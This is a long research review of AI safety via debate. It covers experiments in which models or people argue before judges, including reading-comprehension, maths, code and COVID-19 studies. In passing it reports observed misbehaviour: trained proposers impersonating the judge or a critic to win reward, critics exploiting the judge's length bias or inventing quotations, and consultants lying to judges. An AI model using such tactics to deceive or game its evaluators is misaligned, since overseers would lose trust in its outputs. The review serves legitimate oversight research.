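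This narrows the 2018 claim, but the narrowing was not invented to rescue the new protocol, since Barnes and Christiano had named robustness as a condition in 2020. The 2025 abstract mentions the stability assumption, though the paper's title is less precise. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the mathematics but called the title a bit misleading. She didn't think the protocol solved her original examples, since it had always been possible to reject every suspicious argument and the hard part was accepting the honest ones. Irving agreed with her that the result should not greatly change anyone's view of the problem. The July 2026 revision keeps the title, though its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

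How much the narrowing reduces debate's usefulness depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving said they had not resolved this. They could show that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but a judge may not be able to tell whether the evidence is independent. Barnes acknowledged that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have used poor tactics and could have relied more on separate lines of evidence. New debates on the same physics questions could test that.

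An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Chen, Li and Xun, who are now among the paper's authors, found and corrected the error. With Brown-Cohen, they then designed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. In this protocol, the opponent can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. It guarantees that honesty is the best strategy on each question, not just on average.

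Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can use people's verdicts but has no information about how they reach them. All earlier theory of debate had made this assumption. Cleverer rules therefore cannot end the exclusion of delicate arguments unless they also assume something more about human judgement.

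### A training experiment that did not get far

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in what they describe as the first experiment of its kind. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions about long passages. Stronger language models replaced the human judge.

Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative or near zero. A standard measure of how far training had changed the smallest prover's behaviour stayed almost flat. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims became less relevant to the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator's guesses were all close to 50%.

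Guan and Hou conclude that incentives which work in theory may not be learnable by ordinary training. They call the failure structural rather than a matter of scale, but their evidence does not establish this. They used small models, kept the debates shallow and included no test with hidden flaws, all of which they list as limitations. Their prover also barely changed during training, so the results cannot show what a better learner would learn from the game's incentives. They accept that their results do not refute the protocol.

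Proponents can fairly object to the scale of this test, since Brown-Cohen and Irving had already named a working training setup as the biggest open empirical question and warned that following the protocol exactly might be too restrictive. But the protocol still has no experimental success. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from Google DeepMind, reports that training with debate on maths tasks made models less likely to learn to please an AI judge with wrong answers. That result is encouraging for debate in general, but it does not address errors that neither debater can find.

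In the 2025 discussion, Irving wrote that most experiments since the original proposal had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges and long debates, and requiring very high accuracy, as in her own experiments, rather than a small but statistically significant gain over a baseline. By that standard, a modest success in a short debate would be little evidence that the problem had gone away.

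## Reading-comprehension debates: two failures, then success under new conditions

Sam Bowman's group at New York University set out to measure how often a debate leads a judge to the right answer, which the physics debates at OpenAI had not done. The group published two negative results in 2022 and a positive one in 2023. In 2024, another team reported a similar success with language models as the debaters.

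All four studies used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words that take around 20 minutes to read. People with no time limit get about 90% of the questions right, so the researchers had a fairly reliable answer key and could test judges who had not read the story properly.

### One argument for each answer

In the first study, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories. For each question, the writers produced one argument for the right answer and one for a tempting wrong answer. Each argument could have up to 500 characters and came with one to three short quotes from the story. Writers earned a bonus of 10 cents for each judge they persuaded of a right answer and 50 cents for each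 judge they persuaded of a wrong one.

In one story, a space pilot named Si Pond visits a fashionable bar, and the question is what shows his humility. The right answer is that he does not realise people there will see him as a celebrity. The wrong answer is his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The argument for the wrong answer is that Si does not care about prestige, because a quotation from the story shows he would have preferred a more practical gift. Someone who has not read the story could easily believe this.

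The judges were 194 online workers. A judge read the question and the two answers, started a timer, and had 90 seconds with the whole story. Some judges saw only the story, some also saw the quotes, and some also saw both the quotes and the arguments. Judges could click on a quote to go to its place in the story.

The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50. Parrish and colleagues divided the questions by how they had chosen the wrong answer. In some questions it had fooled most hurried readers, in others most careful readers had called it the best distractor, and in the rest it met both conditions.

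| Wrong answer chosen because | Story only | Story and quotes | Story, quotes and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It met both conditions | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| It had fooled hurried readers | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Careful readers called it the best distractor | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

The quotes raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding the arguments took back 2 to 5 of those points.

Lack of time probably doesn't explain the failure. Parrish and colleagues tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in a pilot, and these made almost no difference. Most judges also finished early. Judges who saw only quotes took a median of 54 seconds, and those who also saw the arguments took 57. Two full-length arguments add about 170 words, too many for most people to read in three seconds, so many judges probably skimmed or ignored them. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had stopped trusting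 the arguments or had never used them. These 21 were no less accurate than the others.

Parrish and colleagues preferred another explanation: the writers had produced the two arguments independently, so neither argument exposed the other's flaws. The researchers suggested that debate might need several turns.

### The replies in April 2022

In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) announced the study the day after the group submitted it. He called it "a very slight update" towards the view that debate is hard to use in practice, and thought it should not change most readers' opinion of the method. He described the test as a constrained, even trivial, application of debate. He said the next step was a debate in which each side can rebut the other.

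This reply is that the test was a toy and a better variant will follow. It was reasonable because the 2018 proposal describes an exchange, and two unconnected statements omit the step where a debater refutes a lie. For the same reason, success in this experiment would have been only weak evidence for debate.

Christiano took a bigger risk in the discussion under Bowman's post. He wrote that he "strongly" suspected multi-turn debates could handle these questions, and that he would consider it significant evidence about debate or about human reasoning if they could not. He added that the debates might have to become quite complicated and that some other method might be easier. But he had named a task and a kind of debate, which is much more specific than saying that a better version will work. He also welcomed the publication of an early negative result and thought researchers published too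 few of them.

Beth Barnes, who had led the physics debates, was less hopeful. She had tried debates about a short story and concluded that they would not work robustly. Many of the questions ask whether the text implies something, and readers often cannot say why they think it does. They combine expectations about what such a story might mean with small cues of style and word choice. They may not know which cues influenced them, in which case an honest debater has nothing definite to show the judge.

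Barnes described a second difficulty, which arises when ten quotes each support an answer weakly. The honest debater has to estimate how much each quote adds and whether the ten are independent or repeat the same evidence. But Barnes guessed that Bowman's result came from debates that were too short, not from either difficulty.

Bowman accepted that debate would fail on some questions. He wanted to know whether there were large families of questions on which it usually succeeded, and whether its failures would be harmless, leaving the judge undecided rather than misled. When another reader asked where single-turn debate might work, he said it would need an extremely careful judge. He expected debates with several turns to be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence them.

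### Adding counter-arguments

That October, the group published its second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The researchers reused the arguments from the first study and hired writers to rebut them. They also recruited better judges, keeping the best 16 of 32 from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges could still consult the story.

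Each judge answered twice, once after the first arguments and again after the counter-arguments. Judges in the comparison condition saw the quotes but none of the arguments. All judges could abstain, and the payments made abstaining worthwhile for a judge who was less than 60% sure in one round and less than 75% sure in a later round. The table shows the second judgments as percentages.

| Abstaining pays below | What the judge saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
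|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Story and quotes | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| 60% | The same, with both rounds of argument | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| 75% | Story and quotes | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| 75% | The same, with both rounds of argument | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

With the lower threshold, 72.8% of judgments were right after the first arguments alone, so the counter-arguments barely changed accuracy. No difference between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant.

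Poor writing does not explain the failure. The researchers read a sample, rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and found that 85% to 90% of the counter-arguments clearly answered the arguments they were meant to rebut. They also noticed that on questions of fact, the writer defending the wrong answer was at a clear disadvantage and had to lie or quote out of context, while on questions of interpretation, such as a story's mood, both sides could sound convincing. This fits Barnes's account of why debates about stories fail.

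Parrish and colleagues concluded that, for reading comprehension, "debate is not a helpful format". That conclusion was too broad to draw from one written round of rebuttal. Bowman was more careful in an update to his post, where he said the group was still broadly optimistic about debate, "but not on this task" and not with such limits on time and discussion. He said they would look for other settings.

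The second study was also a weak test of Christiano's prediction, which allowed for complicated debates. Its debates had only two turns, and nobody could ask a question or continue an unresolved argument.

### Live debates with the story hidden

The group stuck with the task after all, keeping the questions but changing most other things. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people to debate and judge in writing, 12 of them undergraduates on the university's debate team. The judge could no longer see the story, only the passages the debaters quoted.

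1. The judge states how likely each answer seems. This was nearly always close to 50%.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. They may use 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 from the story, which the software highlights as genuine.
3. The judge asks questions and updates the probabilities.
4. The debaters reply in turn, and this continues until the judge stops the debate.

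Judges competed for the best average score, where the score for one debate is

log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and ends 90% confident in an answer scores about −0.25 if it is right and −3.4 if it is wrong. The rule rewards honest probabilities and discourages judges from prolonging the debate until they have seen most of the story.

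The comparison condition was also new. In consultancy, the judge questions a single adviser, who has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer to defend and may write twice as much per turn as a debater. Michael and colleagues intended this as a pessimistic model of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that method, a common way of training chatbots, developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the model may learn only to sound truthful.

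Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, against 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. Michael and colleagues classified the mistakes behind the wrong answers. In 52% of the consultancies that went wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest side failed to present important evidence (46% of wrong answers). In a quarter of the wrong answers in debates, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could expose a lie.

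Judges' scores were less impressive than their accuracy, averaging −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. A judge who said 50% at the start and stopped would have scored better than the consultancy average and only slightly worse than the debate average. The scores were low partly because judges were overconfident. When they were at least 95% sure after a debate, they were right 88% of the time. Debate had not yet fulfilled Bowman's second hope, that it would leave judges undecided when it failed.

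### Was the effect too small?

The forum user habryka (2023) shared the paper in a post titled *Debate helps supervise human experts*, and a reader of the post objected to the paper's optimistic tone. The reader suspected that academic incentives had made a positive conclusion inevitable. The study tested human debate, human consultancy, GPT-4 debate and GPT-4 consultancy, and the only significant difference in accuracy was between the two human conditions (p = 0.04). The reader had never expected much of debate but would still have predicted a larger effect.

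The figures support part of this complaint. The percentages in the error analysis imply 24 wrong judgments in the debates and 25 in the consultancies. One more wrong judgment in the debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06. When Michael and colleagues controlled for differences between judges, the p-value was 0.0487.

The charge of inevitable optimism is weaker because, as another reader pointed out, some of the same researchers had just published two failures and said so in the titles. Michael replied that they had not corrected for multiple comparisons because they had expected this particular difference from the start. He also explained that the sample was small because each debate took about two hours of people's time, and that the debaters' advantage over the judge was access to a story that takes half an hour to read. He expected debate to help more on tasks where experts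 know much more than the judge, but this experiment could not test that prediction.

A coauthor added that he and Michael had together judged 36 debates without a mistake, which suggested that careful judges could exceed 90%. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they were the best two of many judges. Someone with an 84% chance of judging each debate correctly would get 18 in a row right about 4% of the time, so one such record among 19 people would not be surprising.

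### Language models as debaters

Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. The model repeated its quotes, rarely answered its opponent and lied badly. The researchers suggested that it might not yet be skilled enough, or that they had not prompted it well enough. They also predicted that more skilled experts would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate, because skill at lying helps most when no opponent can rebut the lies.

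Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported a test of this idea on the same collection of stories. The researchers used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 arguments for each turn, and a model that had not seen the story picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and software checked every quote against the text. Debaters had 150 words per turn and consultants 300, so that judges read equally long transcripts. The researchers trained 30 people as judges, selected 21 of them, and collected 953 judgments on 47 questions.

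The table compares the two studies, in percent of judgments that were right.

| Study | Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | – | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | – | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60 | 78 | 88 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 |

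The 60% for people without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gap between it and debate is only approximate. The comparison with consultancy is more reliable, and debate also did better than consultancy in every earlier trial in which the team ran both.

The prediction about skill also held. With a language model as judge, accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive and fell as consultants became more persuasive. Human judges were also less accurate with two weaker debaters. In Lakatos's terms this was progressive, because Michael and colleagues had answered a failure with a new prediction, which another team's experiment confirmed.

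Khan and colleagues also found that their human judges tended to be underconfident after debates. When the researchers kept only the judgments with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions, and 94% of those answers were right.

### What changed between the failures and the successes

| | Parrish, one turn | Parrish, two turns | Michael | Khan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time or length | 90 seconds | 5 minutes per judgment | Judge decides, at a small cost per round | Three rounds, 900 words |
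| Judge can read the story | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Judge can question the debaters | No | No | Yes | In one version |
| Verified quotes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison condition | Story, with or without quotes | Story and quotes | Consultancy | Consultancy, and no help |

Michael and colleagues attributed their success to longer debates, the judge's questions and the hidden story. Later experiments cast doubt on the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues were surprised to find that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. They varied the number of rounds only with language models as judges, and one or two rounds worked best. The mistakes of human judges who stopped after one round suggest that people may benefit more from a longer exchange, but nobody compared one round with several for human judges under the new conditions.

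All four studies used verified quotes, but judges in the later ones had less other information. In the 2022 studies, a judge who distrusted the arguments could check the story, and the comparison group had the same quotes, so any benefit had to come from the arguments themselves. In the later studies, the judge could learn about the story only from the debate, and the comparison group had a consultant who was free to leave out the most important passages.

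In a side experiment similar to the 2022 comparison, Khan and colleagues gave a language-model judge only the quotes, only the arguments, or both. The judge did best with quotes alone and worst with arguments alone, because the arguments helped the dishonest side more. This matches what Parrish and colleagues had found with people. In a survey, 81% of Khan's human judges also said they relied mostly on quotes. Much of the value of these debates may therefore come from an opponent selecting evidence the other side would prefer to hide, and less from the reasoning about it.

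Hiding the story was still a fair change, because researchers want debate for questions where the judge cannot check the source, and a judge who can search the text models that situation poorly. But the change also made success easier. A judge who starts at 50% will gain from almost any honest information, so doing better than a judge with no help shows little.

Consultancy is a more demanding comparison, but it assumes an adviser who is wrong half the time, and Michael and colleagues acknowledged that a real assistant may do better. Their judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants and 74% overall, which implies about 88% with honest ones if the two were equally common. If the consultant had defended the right answer in 80% of cases, the same judges would have scored roughly 82%, almost as much as with debate. Debate's measured 10-point advantage therefore applies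 when judges have good reason to distrust the adviser.

### How the predictions fared

Taken literally, Christiano's prediction came true. Debates with several turns led judges to the right answer on hard QuALITY questions 84% to 88% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimated that even perfect judging would reach only about 92.5% accuracy, because some questions are flawed or ambiguous.

However, his prediction was a reply to a particular failure, and it implied that more turns would fix it. The evidence for that is poor. The first attempt to add a turn failed, and the successes came only after the researchers had also hidden the story and replaced the comparison condition. Michael and colleagues warned that their accuracies are not comparable with the earlier ones. None of the four studies kept the 2022 conditions and added a long, interactive debate, which would have tested the prediction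 properly.

Some of Barnes's doubts also remained. Khan and colleagues used only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and judged unambiguous, which removed many of the interpretive questions she had worried about. But in 26% of the debates that misled their judges, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it depended on large inferences beyond the text. Judges still got 12% of the debates wrong, which is consistent with her view that debates about stories do not work robustly.

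*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) extended the comparison with consultancy to a subject on which judges already have opinions, a condition Michael and colleagues had listed as untested. People judged claims about COVID-19 and were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, whatever their prior views. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% changed from a right answer to a wrong one after a debate, compared with 22.9% after a consultancy. Judges who began as sceptics changed their minds in similar ways under both.

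Khan's coauthor Dan Valentine considered hidden information a good way to test debate with the models of the time. But he also said he would count it against debate if stronger debaters failed to help a GPT-4 judge that had the same information they did.

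## Does debate help when the judge has all the information?

In the successful reading-comprehension debates, the debaters could read a story that the judge could not. A debater who quotes the decisive passage supplies a missing fact that any judge can use. But someone overseeing a system that reasons better than she does may have every relevant fact and still be unable to tell whether the reasoning is sound. Proponents had called the 2022 failures a toy version of debate, and critics can say much the same about the later successes. Michael and colleagues themselves described their experiments as only a proxy for supervising systems with broadly superior abilities.

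### Nine tasks, with and without a hidden text

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the objection in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and gave each question one right and one wrong answer. On three datasets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On five others, covering subjects such as school maths, logic and graduate-level science, everyone had only the question and the two answers. The ninth added images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing, and four models acted as judges, three of them weaker than the debaters.

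Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues gave this result little weight, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is probably easy to beat. They found the comparison between debate and the judge answering alone more informative.

When an article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest did better with debate than answering alone. But all the judges did even better when they could read the article. When no text was hidden, the results were mixed.

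| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden text |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the debaters' own model | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues relied mainly on the middle two rows because they thought Gemma was too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger adviser to learn from. Both points are reasonable, but the two remaining results are one marginal success and one null result. Debate made no significant difference on the image questions either.

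The researchers called two further results mildly negative signs. Three rounds of argument worked no better than one, and letting the debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts did not help the judge.

Another result favoured debate. In training, a model would choose which answer to defend, so the researchers also looked at cases where the model was assigned the answer it would have given anyway. In these cases, judges noticed wrong answers much more often in a debate than with an unopposed consultant, but trusted right answers somewhat less. Fabien Roger, who had tested contrast-consistent search, asked in the online discussion of the paper what this comparison could establish. If a model knows the answer more often than people do, they could trust it without a debate, provided that training it to persuade does not teach it to defend answers it thinks are false. Experiments that only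 prompt a model cannot show whether training would do that.

### Two replies, and a more expensive one

Kenton and colleagues wrote that debate would have strong evidence in its favor if it clearly outperformed the judge answering alone, or even matched the judge who reads the article, but that "we see neither". They remained optimistic because they had only prompted the debaters, whereas debate is meant as a training method, and because developers had trained the judges to answer questions, which may not have prepared them to weigh two arguments.

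In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called the DeepMind results "a little bit disappointing". He expected debate to need the kind of investment that developers put into reinforcement learning from human feedback. His reply is harder to test than DeepMind's, since few research groups could spend that much and a failure could always mean that they had spent too little. The DeepMind replies could feasibly be tested by training the debaters or the judge.

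### What happened when researchers trained the debaters

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a language model to win debates against itself. Judges became more accurate as the debaters improved, but the researchers found no such relationship for consultants trained to persuade. This supports the first reply, but the task was again reading comprehension in which the judges could not see the text.

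In 2026 two teams trained debaters on maths problems that the judge could see in full. In both experiments, the model proposed a solution in one role and criticised it in another, and a weaker, fixed judge decided whether to accept it. The teams measured whether the proposed solutions improved. For comparison, they also trained one proposer without a critic and another directly on the answer key.

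Wells and colleagues described the first experiment in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*. They had expected debate to fall between the other two methods, and with a weak judge it did. But the critic learned to denounce every solution in emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The researchers cautioned that their curves came from a single random seed and that they had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts.

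Kenton led the second experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which used harder problems and more capable models. The table gives peak accuracy on problems the model had not trained on.

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2 percentage points, or about 45%, of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The researchers put more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the proposer learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic, and its accuracy declined. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

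This is the best evidence so far for the reply that trained debaters would do better, since the judge had the whole problem and solution. However, the success depended on limiting critics to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, critics soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers. The researchers think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic also began to invent quotations. Letting the proposer reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level with the stronger judge.

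One side experiment is directly relevant to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The researchers rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. This critic learned slowly, but another critic trained only to classify solutions became accurate, which suggests that recognizing the truth was easier than convincing this judge of it.

The second reply, that judges need training, has been tested less. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* trained its judges, but they saw only the parts of an image that the debaters chose to reveal, so the information gap remained.

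### Human judges

Most studies with people also leave some information gap. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the study about COVID-19, 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptics, judged 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The AI debaters, both GPT-4o, had scientific sources for each claim, while the judges relied on what the debaters cited.

| | Before | After |
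|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The 10-point difference after the discussions was statistically significant overall, but not among sceptics, for whom it was 4.7 points. As in the reading-comprehension debates, a more reliable consultant would have narrowed the difference. The study's breakdown implies that judges were right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the truth and 37% when it defended a falsehood, so a consultant that defended the truth 70% of the time would have done about as well as debate. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, raises a similar problem for oversight methods in general. It reanalyses an apparent success and compares it with people who answer for themselves when they know the answer and otherwise defer to the AI.

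A group at New York University tried to create a real gap in expertise. In *NYU code debates update postmortem*, five people who could not program judged which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. They could see the code and search the web. The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies, then dropped the project because the models argued too badly for wrong answers. For example, one consultant had to argue that a function that counts sentences beginning with "I" would find one in "Hello world", and it appealed to an abstract, metaphorical reading of the code.

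The project's author did not consider this a negative result for debate, because judges had done so well with a single consultant that the pilots could not represent an AI system capable of deceiving them. This is a fair objection to the test, since the group had included consultancy partly to check for this problem. The same objection would have weakened a positive result, because an opponent adds little when the lies are already obvious.

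The largest recent study is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 507 people, each of whom judged only one question. Both debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had any text hidden from the judge. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and the researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic.

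In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while in the consultant condition it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate gain looks larger than it is because that group happened to start well below chance. The percentages imply that 53 of its 92 people ended with the right answer, and a group that guessed would finish at least that far from half about one time in six. But two other groups also read debates before discussing them, and their accuracy rose too. Across all three groups, about 320 people in total, accuracy rose from roughly 48% to 59%, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

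This is evidence that debate can help people even when no document is hidden from them. It is weaker evidence that debate helps them reason, because the debaters still had information that the judge lacked. For example, one question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or supported exploratory research. A judge who gets this wrong lacks a fact that Claude learned in training.

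### Does style beat substance?

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked whether rhetoric can sway human judges. They generated debates about four detective stories with known culprits, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to use logical fallacies, needless jargon, extra length or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to hold on to the first thing they hear. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

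The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whichever suspect that side accused. The researchers had registered this hypothesis in advance. None of the four techniques had a significant effect by itself, though all the estimates were in the same direction.

The title overstates what the experiment showed. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon, as debate relies on opponents to do. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. Even so, nobody has tested on these stories whether a live opponent would have neutralised these tricks, so a defender who says one would have is making a prediction. The judges also had not read the stories, so the debaters controlled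 what the judges knew about each case.

### Weaker models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. The table shows the percentage accuracy of judges that the researchers had not prompted to hold a particular belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 |
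| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these models already knew the answers, so debate could do little to improve their accuracy but could lower it considerably.

The code and logic experiments by Elasky and Nakasako are closer to a pure test of reasoning, because the judge sees the complete problem and the proposed answer. Their first results, reported in February 2026, were mostly negative. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and judges did as well or better when they saw the debaters' answers without the arguments.

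In May 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported better results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* for a format in which one model proposes an answer and a critic may agree or disagree. They compared this with a proposer who defends its answer unopposed, a fairer baseline than a consultant forced to lie. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge who approves everything does badly.

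| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

With a simpler prompt, the third gain fell to 7.3 points. The debater was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairings, so that advantage does not explain the pattern. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They derived this condition from the same five pairings and call it a hypothesis. Researchers can measure both parts of the condition on a new pairing before running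 any debates, so further tests could easily refute it.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from a single independent critique, so the result only weakly supports the original idea that an exchange of arguments exposes lies. A reader of a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". The researchers agreed that their form of debate is not adversarial.

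In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues reported a compatible result on questions about common misconceptions, where more capable judges did better but more capable debaters won no more often. They took this as a sign that a good overseer could withstand very persuasive systems.

### What would count against debate?

When the judge has all the information but weaker reasoning, the evidence suggests that a competent critic can help a somewhat weaker AI judge check maths, code and logic, and that training with such a critic can make a model less likely to exploit the judge. The gaps in ability in these experiments were modest, and a computer could verify the answers. No study has shown the same benefits for people judging arguments they could not have followed alone, and none of these experiments tested prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed for errors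 that neither side can find.

Some proponents have said what would change their minds. Valentine's condition was that stronger debaters fail to help a GPT-4 judge that has the same information as they do. Carro and colleagues' result with GPT-4o comes close to meeting it, although the same judge did improve, from 53.8% to 60.9%, when the researchers had prompted it with a true or false belief about the topic. Gould and colleagues wrote in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* that if training doesn't help on tasks with checkable answers, it "almost certainly won't on fuzzy ones". In the DeepMind maths experiment, training did help, by 2 percentage points.

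Kenton and colleagues said in 2024 what strong success would look like, but they did not say how many failures, or what kind, would lead them to abandon debate. No one in these studies has set such a threshold for human judges either, whose verdicts debate was originally meant to improve.
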